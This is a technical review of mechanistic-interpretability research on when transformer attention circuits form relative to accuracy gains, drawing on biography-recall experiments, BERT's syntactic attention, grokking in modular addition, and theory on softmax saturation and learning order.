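For the 12-layer models $\alpha$ was about 0.7. A sequence ten times rarer than another therefore needed only about a fifth as many presentations, and the model memorised it about twice as late instead of ten times as late. If the amount stored per presentation grows with training time as $t^{\beta}$, this implies

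$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

or about 2.3 for these models and 5.7 for the one-layer models, where $\alpha$ was about 0.85. The acceleration continues only up to a limit, which is higher in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it partly to attention, so the exponent does not measure how fast attention itself improves. Random bits are also a long way from biographies, in which heads have to find a name wherever it occurs in the sentence.

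### Why recall keeps rising once the circuit exists

A model has to store more facts as the number of people grows, but the routing it needs stays the same. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a biography dataset with 120,000 people and five attributes each, or 600,000 facts, in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. If each attribute had 100 equally likely values, one fact would take 6.6 bits and the whole set about 4 million bits. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that their models could store between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the facts would occupy between 4 and 8 million parameters, and doubling the number of people would double that range.

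Storing even one fact takes time. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training OLMo models from intermediate checkpoints and inserted passages about fictional entities. In one condition, they inserted the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability the model gave to the passage's facts rose soon after each insertion, then declined until the next. The facts became established only because each rise was larger than the decline that followed.

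In a large population, the model will give the right answer the highest probability for frequently mentioned people well before it does for others. Average accuracy can therefore keep rising for thousands of steps with no further change in routing.

In Zucchet's results, the plateau lasts longer when the training data includes more people, even though the model needs the same attention patterns for a large population as for a small one. This is probably because attending to a name reduces the loss only if the model has already stored something about that person. With more people, each appears less often, so the model has stored less about any of them and training gives the heads a weaker signal to attend to names.

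Zucchet and his colleagues tested this by making some people appear much more often than others during training, while still testing recall equally across the whole population. The model left the plateau earlier. Zucchet's explanation is that the model first stores something about the frequent people, which helps attention develop, and better attention then speeds up learning about everyone else. So "circuit first, facts second" is a simplification, since the circuit seems to need a little stored content to form. The same interaction is central to theoretical accounts of learning order.

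Zucchet infers, however, that the model forgets most of the knowledge it used early in the plateau. If so, it keeps the routing it learned during the plateau but has to learn most of the facts afterwards.

### Does attention stop changing?

The patching experiment shows when attention becomes good enough for fast learning, but not whether it stays fixed afterwards. A head that gives 80 per cent of its weight to the last name may be enough to end the plateau, and that share could still rise to 95 per cent while the model stores the facts.

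In Nguyen and colleagues' models, attention did go on improving. The classifier's accuracy kept rising after it had passed 80 per cent, and copies with frozen attention went on getting better at new sequences throughout training. The old MLP weights also restored recall only to above-chance accuracy when combined with later attention, which would be surprising if the attention had not changed in between. (The change of dataset may have caused some of that.)

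Theory also gives a reason to expect attention to keep changing. Wang and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that learns two sets of weights together, one for attention and one for the associations between tokens and answers. Under their simplifying assumptions, the attention given to a token is linked throughout training to the strength of its stored associations, so attention keeps shifting as long as the associations do. They assume that attention learns much more slowly than the associations, but the biography experiments suggest the reverse, so their model cannot establish which comes first. The model does show how attention could change slightly while stored knowledge grows a lot.

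The idea that attention becomes adequate early and then improves more slowly fits all of these results better than the idea that it stops changing early. If so, a recognisable recall pattern in a single checkpoint would show that the model can learn facts quickly from that point, but it would be weak evidence of how many facts the model has already learned.

### From biographies to ordinary pretraining

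Synthetic biographies favour shared routing because every sentence has a similar form and the templates vary while the facts stay the same. To test the effect of this variation, Wang and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of Pythia-160M on either one or five biographies per person, then tested it on new wordings. With five, it predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 95.4 per cent of the time on the training texts and 94.7 per cent on the new ones. With one, the figures were 95.8 and 15.4 per cent. They explain that a model trained on only one wording of each fact attends to the template and relies too little on the name, because the words around the name also help to predict the answer. High accuracy on the training text therefore doesn't show that a general recall circuit has formed. Web text repeats well-known facts in many wordings but may offer only one for an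 obscure fact, so the same model could recall well-known facts in new wordings and fail to recall obscure ones.

In OLMo-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, the heads involved in recall did not settle early. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 training steps and the final model to trace which heads contributed to predictions in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". Accuracy reached 80 per cent by step 25,000 on facts about places and by step 70,000 on facts about people. The number of contributing heads rose from 113 of 1,024 at the first checkpoint to 423 in the final model.

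The heads that served only particular answers changed most. The overlap between these heads in the final model and at the preceding checkpoint was only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. That comparison covers a long period, from step 200,000 to the end of training after step 651,000. Hakimi and colleagues describe the "general" heads, which on average contribute to more than a tenth of the tokens in a test sentence, as much more consistent. But the number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, so even if every early one had kept its role, the overlap between the first and final sets could have been at most 0.4.

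These findings are evidence against the whole recall circuit being complete before most facts are stored, but they don't rule out an early plateau like the one Zucchet found. The first checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when basic routing for names could already have been in place for a while. The method also measures a head's contribution to a prediction, which can change with its OV circuit even if its attention pattern stays the same.

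*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* reports a pattern closer to early settling in models that continue their pretraining on new knowledge. Heads that move information to the final position are almost absent at first and emerge during an initial phase. The proportions of the different types of head then stabilise, though individual heads may still have changed roles, as they did in OLMo-7B.

If shared routing still limited factual learning late in pretraining, later checkpoints should gain more from each new fact they see. Chang and colleagues found no significant increase in OLMo-7B between checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, even with a constant learning rate. An acceleration like the one Nguyen and colleagues found in small models may therefore have ended in OLMo-7B before 170 billion tokens. The early checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter OLMo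 learned much less stably than later ones, which would fit a smaller model taking longer to reach that point. However, Chang and colleagues did not measure attention, and other shared abilities, such as understanding the passage, could produce the same result.

Models keep learning facts late in training. In the models studied in *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing knowledge back to the pretraining data, the share of newly encountered facts that the model learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. The models also forgot facts throughout training.

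Recall accuracy in a language model can also lag because the model gives a generic word a higher probability than the answer. Given "Madrid is located in", the Pythia model with one billion parameters assigned "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" only 0.079. After Chen and colleagues reduced some of its MLP weights to their strongest components, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. The model had already stored the association, but a test that counted only its most probable next word would have missed it.

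## Grammar in BERT and modular addition: structure before the rise in accuracy

When Pythia completed "Madrid is located in", the model contained the right association, but something else dominated its output. Two studies from 2023 found a related pattern during training, in which structure formed inside a model before accuracy rose. In the language model BERT, the structure formed in the attention patterns, and accuracy followed within about 10,000 steps. In small transformers trained on modular addition, test accuracy lagged by about 8,000 steps, but most of the evidence for the early structure comes from parts of the network other than attention.

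### Scoring attention against grammar

BERT is a masked language model. In training, it has to fill in tokens that the developers have hidden, using the words on both sides, so its heads can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. In a trained BERT, some heads concentrate on words that stand in a particular grammatical relation to each other. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, studied when this "syntactic attention structure" develops and whether the model's grammar depends on it. (Angelica Chen, the first author, is not the Chen of the trigger-token experiments.)

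They compared attention with dependency parses, in which almost every word has a parent that it modifies or completes. In "builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". They took a head's guess at the parent of word $x_i$ to be the word most strongly linked to it by attention in either direction:

$$f_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\, \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji})$$

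Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. If the weight between "ugly" and "nests" is at most 0.5 in either direction, but the weight from "builds" to "ugly" is 0.6, the head's prediction for "ugly" is "builds", which is wrong.

Because heads specialise, Chen and colleagues chose the head that predicted each type of relation most accurately. They then measured the share of correct predictions across all relations, called the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*.

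The score counts a guess as correct whether the parent gets slightly more attention than any other word or much more. It also uses whichever head is best for each relation, so it could stay flat while one head replaced another. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that the heads behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia models often change after accuracy has stabilised.

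Chen and colleagues tested BERT's grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hid each token of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT was correct if the grammatical sentence had the higher total, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

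### Attention first, then grammatical accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained 12-layer BERT models from three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. Each step covered 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. The loss dropped steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off, although it was less stable in some seeds than in others. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop.

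They dated each onset by finding where a curve bends upwards most sharply. For a measure $f$ and a spacing of $\Delta$ steps, the onset is the step $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

Each onset marks only the start of a rise. Their order therefore shows that grammatical attention began to rise before grammatical accuracy did, but not that attention had settled by then.

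Accuracy soon levelled off too. BLiMP accuracy averaged 0.74 at step 100,000 and 0.75 at step 300,000, while the loss fell from 1.77 to 1.55. BERT kept getting better at predicting words, but not noticeably better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The gap here is much shorter than the one between induction heads and few-shot accuracy in Pythia.

The complexity of BERT's internal representations rose between the two onsets, although it fell for most of training. Chen and colleagues measured complexity mainly by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of vectors. They interpret the rise as a period in which the model rapidly takes in information. That would fit the biography experiments, where models learned routing first and stored most facts later, but the measure does not show what BERT was storing.

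However, a higher UAS does not indicate a better model. Across 25 publicly released BERT models that differed in their random seeds, UAS correlated with neither loss nor BLiMP accuracy. In the five models with intermediate checkpoints, UAS again rose sharply and levelled off within 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show whether UAS or accuracy rose first.

### Suppressing and promoting grammatical attention

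To test whether accuracy depends on this attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to BERT's training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on hidden tokens, and the sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words. For each pair, $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight any head gives from one word to the other plus the largest weight in the opposite direction. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

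| Grammatical attention | BLiMP accuracy, step 100,000 | BLiMP accuracy, step 300,000 | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.77 | 1.55 |
| Promoted throughout | 0.74 | 0.77 | 2.39 | 2.17 |
| Suppressed throughout | 0.67 | 0.62 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 1.55 |

With suppression throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear onset, and accuracy stayed lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs syntactic attention structure to handle complex grammar. The experiment is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but the penalty affects more than grammar because it discourages every head from attending strongly between related words, even when one word only helps the model guess the meaning of the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may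 be something closely associated with the structure they measured. The suppressed models also stayed above 50 per cent accuracy, so they could judge some of the pairs in other ways.

Promoting the structure made the loss much worse and left accuracy at step 100,000 unchanged. In these models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply after UAS did but before UAS levelled off. Grammatical accuracy may therefore improve only once attention reaches a certain level, but it can improve while attention is still changing.

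Brief suppression had the opposite effect from lasting suppression. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, UAS rose earlier and further than in ordinary training, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower. By step 300,000, the difference in model quality was no longer statistically significant.

Their explanation is that grammatical attention competes with another way of predicting words. When a penalty suppressed grammatical attention, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, well before grammatical attention usually appears. The model seemed to rely on words further away in the text. If the penalty continued past this point, UAS never rose sharply, and removing the penalty during this transition produced the worst models on every measure.

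When the different schedules shifted the onset of grammatical attention, the onset of grammatical accuracy still came after it. If this order were just a coincidence of ordinary training, we would not expect accuracy to shift along with attention.

Later work confirms that the structure appears abruptly, but suggests that training time may not be the only reason. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and measured UAS at the checkpoint where each model performed best on held-out text. UAS rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. In ordinary training, a model that has taken more steps has usually also seen more text, so the sudden onset during training may be partly due to how much text a model needs before grammatical heads become useful.

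Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. When there was little data and the training penalty on large weights (regularisation) was weak, the model's heads could develop different attention patterns by fitting chance features of the training sample. This specialisation did not help on new data, so a distinctive attention pattern is not enough to show that a head has learned something general.

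### How a small transformer adds on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 plus 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to predict $(a + b) \bmod 113$ from an input of the form "$a\ b\ =$". They trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. They used all the training pairs in every step, so each epoch (one pass through the training data) was one training step.

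The models reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs early. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these models had learned.

The finished model represents each number as an angle. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, it turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. It then combines them using the rule for the cosine of a sum, and the matching rule for sines:

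$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

Here $x$ stands for $w_k a$ and $y$ for $w_k b$, so the result is the cosine of $w_k(a+b)$.

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency would hardly distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. An answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998 at $k = 14$, but -0.990 at $k = 35$. The model uses five key frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

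Attention does part of the calculation. At the "=" position, a head divides nearly all its attention between $a$ and $b$, and the share going to $a$ is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + g(a) - g(b)$$

where $g(x) = r\cos(w_k x + \varphi)$ is a wave whose frequency, height $r$ and shift $\varphi$ depend on the head. In two of the four heads, this share multiplies values that contain waves of the same frequency, which gives some of the products needed for the addition rule. The other two heads mainly strengthen the signal from the inputs. An induction head finds a relevant token, but here both numbers are always relevant, and the proportions in which the head combines them carry information about the answer.

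### Three phases of grokking

Nanda and colleagues then went back through training with two measures based on the key frequencies. For restricted loss, they kept only the waves in the model's output that the general algorithm uses, then measured the loss. A fall in restricted loss means that the general algorithm is improving. For excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies instead and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing a few frequencies does little harm if the model answers those pairs from memory, so excluded loss rises when the model begins to use the general algorithm even for pairs it has memorised.

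They divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400).** The training loss and excluded loss fell together, while the test loss and restricted loss stayed high. The model was learning the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The training loss and test loss both stayed flat, so the ordinary curves gave no sign that the model was changing its method.
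- **Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000).** The test loss suddenly dropped as the model shed its memorised solution.

Four more runs from different seeds went through the same phases. Memorisation ended at about step 1,400 in every run, but the timing of the later phases varied.

The cleanup seems to depend on weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using one general algorithm. Once the general algorithm can answer the training pairs, the memorised solution reduces the loss very little, so weight decay gradually removes it. Nanda and colleagues found that their models did not grok without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation.

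### Competition from the memorised solution

During circuit formation, the model contains a general algorithm that is improving and a memorised solution that is still strong, and both contribute to the logits. On a training pair they raise the score of the same answer, but on a new pair the memorised solution adds scores unrelated to the correct sum, and these can outweigh those from the general algorithm.

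Nanda and colleagues tested this by keeping only the five key frequencies in the output. Doing this during training improved accuracy, so the model could already generalise before it had removed the interfering part. Even in the finished model, keeping only these frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, likewise attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised algorithm.

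*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) places some of the interference in the final linear layer. The researchers separated this layer from everything before it, including attention and the MLP blocks. They trained a new linear classifier on the model's internal representations and compared its accuracy with the model's own. Across several grokking tasks, the representations improved gradually from early in training, but the model's own final layer overfitted the training examples before grokking. This contradicts an earlier account in which the representations stay almost unchanged until the model groks.

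The delay also depends on limited training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, the models generalised immediately. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also reports that the delay for addition modulo 97 disappears with larger training fractions.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a small transformer without MLP blocks to continue repeated sequences, a task that calls for induction heads. Test loss improved long after training loss when the model had only 512 training examples, but the two fell together, still abruptly, when it saw new sequences at every step. Loss can therefore drop suddenly even if the model has not first memorised its training data. Since large language models mostly train on text they have not seen before, the delay in modular addition is a poor guide to how long their accuracy should lag behind the formation of their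 circuits.

### How a threshold adds to the delay

Accuracy can delay the visible improvement further, because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose that a model is choosing between two answers to a new addition problem. The general algorithm raises the logit of the right answer from 1 to 7 over training, while the memorised solution keeps a wrong answer at 6. The softmax then gives these results:

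| Logit of right answer | Logit of wrong answer | Probability of right answer | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 1 |

By the third row, the loss has fallen by about three quarters, but accuracy is still zero.

In this example, the right answer has to pass the level that the memorised solution sets, so weakening that solution would help as much as strengthening the general algorithm. If the right answer stayed at 5 and the wrong one fell from 6 to 4, the probability of the right answer would again be 0.731, and the answer would count as correct.

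Researchers can separate the two causes of delay. Competition from a memorised solution changes the model's predictions, so removing the memorised contribution should improve accuracy. A threshold affects only how a test scores those predictions, and measuring the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong logit removes its effect. Both can operate at once, but the threshold cannot explain the whole delay in Nanda and colleagues' models, because test loss has no threshold and also stayed high until cleanup.

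The threshold does not explain the results for BERT either. When Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the attention weight on the related word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, both new measures still rose abruptly. Nor is there comparable evidence that a memorised solution was hiding BERT's grammatical ability. More likely, the short delay occurred because the rest of the model still had to learn to use the words its heads were attending to, though Chen and colleagues did not measure that separately.

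### Which measurements concern attention?

The BERT experiments are evidence about attention heads specifically, because UAS measures attention patterns directly at many checkpoints and the added loss term acts on those patterns. BLiMP accuracy depends on the whole model, including changes in the MLP blocks and the output layer that UAS would not detect.

Nanda and colleagues calculated restricted and excluded loss from the final logits, so these measures combine the effects of attention and everything after it. They also tracked how strongly a few frequencies dominated the input embeddings and the map from MLP neurons to logits. This concentration increased slowly at first and sharply during cleanup. They tracked the sum of squared weights too, but it covers the whole network. They described the wave-like attention patterns only in the finished model, so their results don't show when those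 patterns formed or whether they settled before cleanup.

*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) summarises their result by locating the general circuit in the embeddings, the MLP and the readout, which leaves out the two heads that help with the multiplication. Attention was also essential to the finished model, since removing all the heads' outputs raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing. But grokking does not require attention heads. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies it in fully connected networks, which have no heads and also learn to represent numbers as positions on a circle.

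The measures may not carry over unchanged to other tasks. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), concentration on a few frequencies tracked grokking well for modular addition, but for modular multiplication a better indicator was whether the weights favoured either sines or cosines. Restricted and excluded loss are also limited because Nanda and colleagues had to get the key frequencies from the finished model before looking for them at earlier checkpoints.

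## What decides whether attention or the readout is learned first

In the biography and BERT experiments, useful attention patterns appeared before accuracy rose. Mathematical work on very small transformers, mostly single-layer, helps explain when to expect this order. In most of these models, the readout begins to learn first, because attention gets no useful training signal until the readout treats different tokens differently. Attention may still stop changing first, either because the softmax has become insensitive to further changes in the scores or because the readout already predicts well with the current attention pattern.

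### Softmax saturation

In gradient descent, the basic method of training, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For query and key weights, this gradient depends on how strongly attention responds to a change in a score. If $a$ is the attention weight on the correct token and $z$ is that token's score, then

$$\frac{da}{dz} = a(1-a)$$

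The response is largest when $a$ is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as $a$ approaches 1. The table's last column gives the attention weight after the correct token's score rises by 1 while the other scores stay the same.

| Attention on correct token | $a(1-a)$ | Attention after score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.731 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.981 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.996 |

An attention pattern can therefore look finished while the query and key weights behind it are still changing. Long inputs only slightly delay the point at which it looks finished. If the highest of $T$ scores exceeds every other by at least $\Delta$, the other tokens together receive at most $(T-1)e^{-\Delta}$ of the attention, a bound given in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026). With 100 visible tokens, the other 99 receive at most 3.3 per cent of the attention when $\Delta$ is 8, and at most 0.06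 per cent when it is 12.

The value weights do not lose their gradients in the same way. For a head that sees only two tokens, with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output is $a v_1 + (1-a) v_2$. *LASER* (2024), which proposes a modified form of attention, shows that the output changes with the first token's score at the rate

$$(v_1 - v_2)\,a(1-a)$$

By contrast, the output changes with $v_1$ itself at the rate $a$. At $a = 0.99$, the score's gradient has a factor of 0.0099, while the value's gradient has a factor of 0.99, which is 100 times larger. At $a = 0.5$, the value's factor is only twice as large. These ratios are only part of the comparison, because both gradients also depend on the remaining prediction error, and the score's gradient depends on how much the two values differ. But they show how the OV circuit and later layers can keep learning from wrong answers when the attention pattern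 hardly moves.

*Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that saturation effectively locks the weights. This is exactly true only in the limit where a head puts all its attention on one token. In that case, according to *Echo* (2026), the gradient for the query is zero if the keys and values stay fixed. A softmax with finite scores never reaches that limit, and in a deeper model earlier layers can change the queries and keys. Many models also train with optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean an equally small step.

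A head can also saturate on a wrong token. If it gives the correct token only 1 per cent of its attention, $a(1-a)$ is again 0.0099, so it gets just as weak a signal to correct itself. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* treats saturation as a plausible cause of unstable training.

Theorists disagree on whether training pushes attention all the way to one token, largely because they analyse different models. In the simplified model of *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), training in infinitely small steps pushes all attention to the token with the initial advantage. An earlier analysis found that attention can almost stop changing while still spread over several tokens.

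### Scan and Snap

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies next-token prediction in a model with one attention layer followed by a decoder, which turns the attended tokens into a prediction. It assumes that the input is very long, that the model has no information about token order, and that the decoder learns much faster than attention. It replaces the usual weight matrices with two tables, one for attention scores and one for the decoder, each holding a number for every pair of tokens. Both tables start at zero.

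In their data, some tokens appear before only one possible next token, while others, like "the" in English, appear before many. At first the model attends to every position equally. During the scanning phase, attention moves away from the common tokens and towards the distinctive ones. Distinctive tokens that occur more often with the current token also pull ahead of rarer ones. If tokens $A$ and $B$ make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of a sequence, the attention they receive, $c_A$ and $c_B$, follows

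$$\left(\frac{c_A}{c_B}\right)^2 - 1 = \chi(t)\left[\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

where $\chi(t)$ is a growth factor that starts at 1. Suppose that $A$ is twice as common as $B$. It then begins with twice as much attention, and by the time $\chi$ has reached 5 it has four times as much.

In the snapping phase, attention nearly freezes. This begins at about step

$$t_0 = \frac{2K \ln M}{\eta_Y}$$

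where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\eta_Y$ the decoder's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. Each step uses one sequence. For $K = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$, attention would snap after about 138 steps with a decoder learning rate of 1, and after about 1,380 with a rate of 0.1. The shorter time is only a rough illustration, because the theory requires a learning rate below 1 and far more than $K^2$ steps, which is 100 here. The formula also leaves out a correction that shrinks slowly as the vocabulary grows.

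After $t_0$, the growth factor rises no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps. At a logarithmic rate, attention would change about as much between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so a researcher comparing nearby checkpoints would probably call it stable.

The signal that reaches attention is the product of the decoder's weights and the prediction error. At the start the decoder's weights are zero, so there is no signal. It grows as the decoder learns, then fades as the predictions become accurate. Attention freezes because of this fading, not because the softmax saturates. A faster decoder reaches that point sooner and leaves attention less concentrated. Tian and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data by raising the decoder's learning rate from 1 to 10. On larger synthetic datasets, the effect appeared only when the decoder's learning rate was more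 than about twice that of attention, in line with their assumption. They also trained models with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the lowest layer became concentrated and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed constant.

This explains well why attention settles early, but not why accuracy would keep rising long afterwards. The decoder's updates are proportional to the same prediction error, so they shrink too, and by the time attention suddenly settles, the decoder has already learned much of what it needs for this task. Accuracy could keep rising for much longer only if the readout had more to learn than attention did, as when a model has to store facts about many people.

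### When value weights grow first

Tian and colleagues assumed that the readout learns faster. In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023), Li, Li and Risteski found a similar order when they trained all the weights of a one-layer model together. The model had to fill in hidden words in artificial documents. Each document drew on a few of ten topics, and each topic had ten words of its own. All the weight matrices started with random values close to zero.

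During the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew considerably while the query and key matrices stayed near zero, so each position attended almost equally to every other. Between steps 400 and 1,000, the query and key matrices grew, while the value matrix levelled off in size but continued to rotate.

The value matrix starts learning before the query and key matrices when those begin close to zero. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so a small change in either matrix hardly affects the score while the other is still close to zero. The value matrix multiplies a weighted average of the input, and the weights already sum to 1, so it gets a substantial gradient from the first step.

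The task also made the readout easy to learn before attention. An equal average over a document's words shows the document's topics, and the value matrix can use this to favour other words from the same topics. Li and colleagues found that training the value matrix alone, with attention fixed at equal weights, gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything. An equal average would be far less useful if the task depended on one word among hundreds.

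Li and colleagues also saw two roughly similar stages in a four-layer transformer they trained on Wikipedia. The value matrices grew for about 100 steps before the query and key matrices began to grow. But the stages depended on the starting weights and learning rate, and Li and colleagues say they are not usually visible with common default settings.

Small starting weights also delay the learning of attention in the one-layer model that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Focus and Dilution*. The token embeddings and output layer begin to learn while the attention weights barely change. Attention then grows quickly and focuses on frequent tokens. This changes the embeddings, which gradually weakens the focus, and the cycle restarts when the model begins to distinguish rarer tokens. *Focus and Dilution* reports the same cycle in experiments on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection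 of simple children's stories. An attention pattern that looks settled at several checkpoints may therefore become less focused later.

### Why attention may need a partly trained readout

In these two models, attention is delayed mainly because its own weights are small. It can also be delayed because it has nothing to learn from until the readout has changed. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) proved this for a simple task. A one-layer model must decide whether a string of symbols contains a particular target symbol, and it has to learn which symbol is the target from labelled examples. Strings can be any length, and half of them contain the target.

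The model's score for a string is

$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. The score should be $+1$ if the target is present and $-1$ if not. An ideal model gives the target an output weight of 2 and all other symbols a weight of zero, and puts nearly all its attention on the target whenever it occurs.

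Training only the output weights cannot make up for equal attention. With ideal output weights, a string consisting only of the target gets the correct score of $+1$. But if the target is one symbol out of four, it receives a quarter of the attention and the score is $-0.5$. If it is one out of 100, the score is $-0.98$. Increasing the target's output weight would correct the scores of long strings but make those of short strings far too high.

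Attention can't be learned alone if every symbol has the same output weight. Because the attention weights always sum to 1, moving attention from one symbol to another leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient for attention is zero even if the model is getting half the strings wrong. Once the target's output weight exceeds the others, moving attention to the target changes the score and attention can improve.

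Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that training only attention or only the output weights cannot reach an arbitrarily low loss for every possible target. Taking one gradient step on attention from equal weights and then training the output weights cannot do so either. A three-phase plan can, by taking one step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, and then training the output weights while attention stays fixed.

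They compared the plans with ordinary joint training on this task and several others. In the OR task, the model has to decide whether a string contains at least one of two unknown targets, and in the AND task, whether it contains both. In the even-pairs task, it effectively has to decide whether the first and last symbols match. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 runs from random starting weights. For AND, the attention phases lasted several steps instead of one.

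| Training plan | Single target | OR | AND | Even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show the effect of improving the readout alone, with the attention pattern fixed. In the final phase, accuracy rose from 78 to 100 per cent on OR and from 50 to 100 per cent on even pairs. Accuracy on the single-target task was already perfect, so the final phase only reduced the loss. These gains closely resemble the arithmetic example at the beginning, except that here the experimenters held attention fixed.

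In joint training on the single-target task, attention did not settle long before learning ended. The output weights began to separate while attention was almost unchanged. The target's lead in attention over any other symbol reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127, and the output weights converged over the same period. The target's output weight sometimes rose above its ideal value, then fell back as attention became more concentrated. The three-phase plan shows that a model can learn the task in separate stages, but models do not normally learn it that way.

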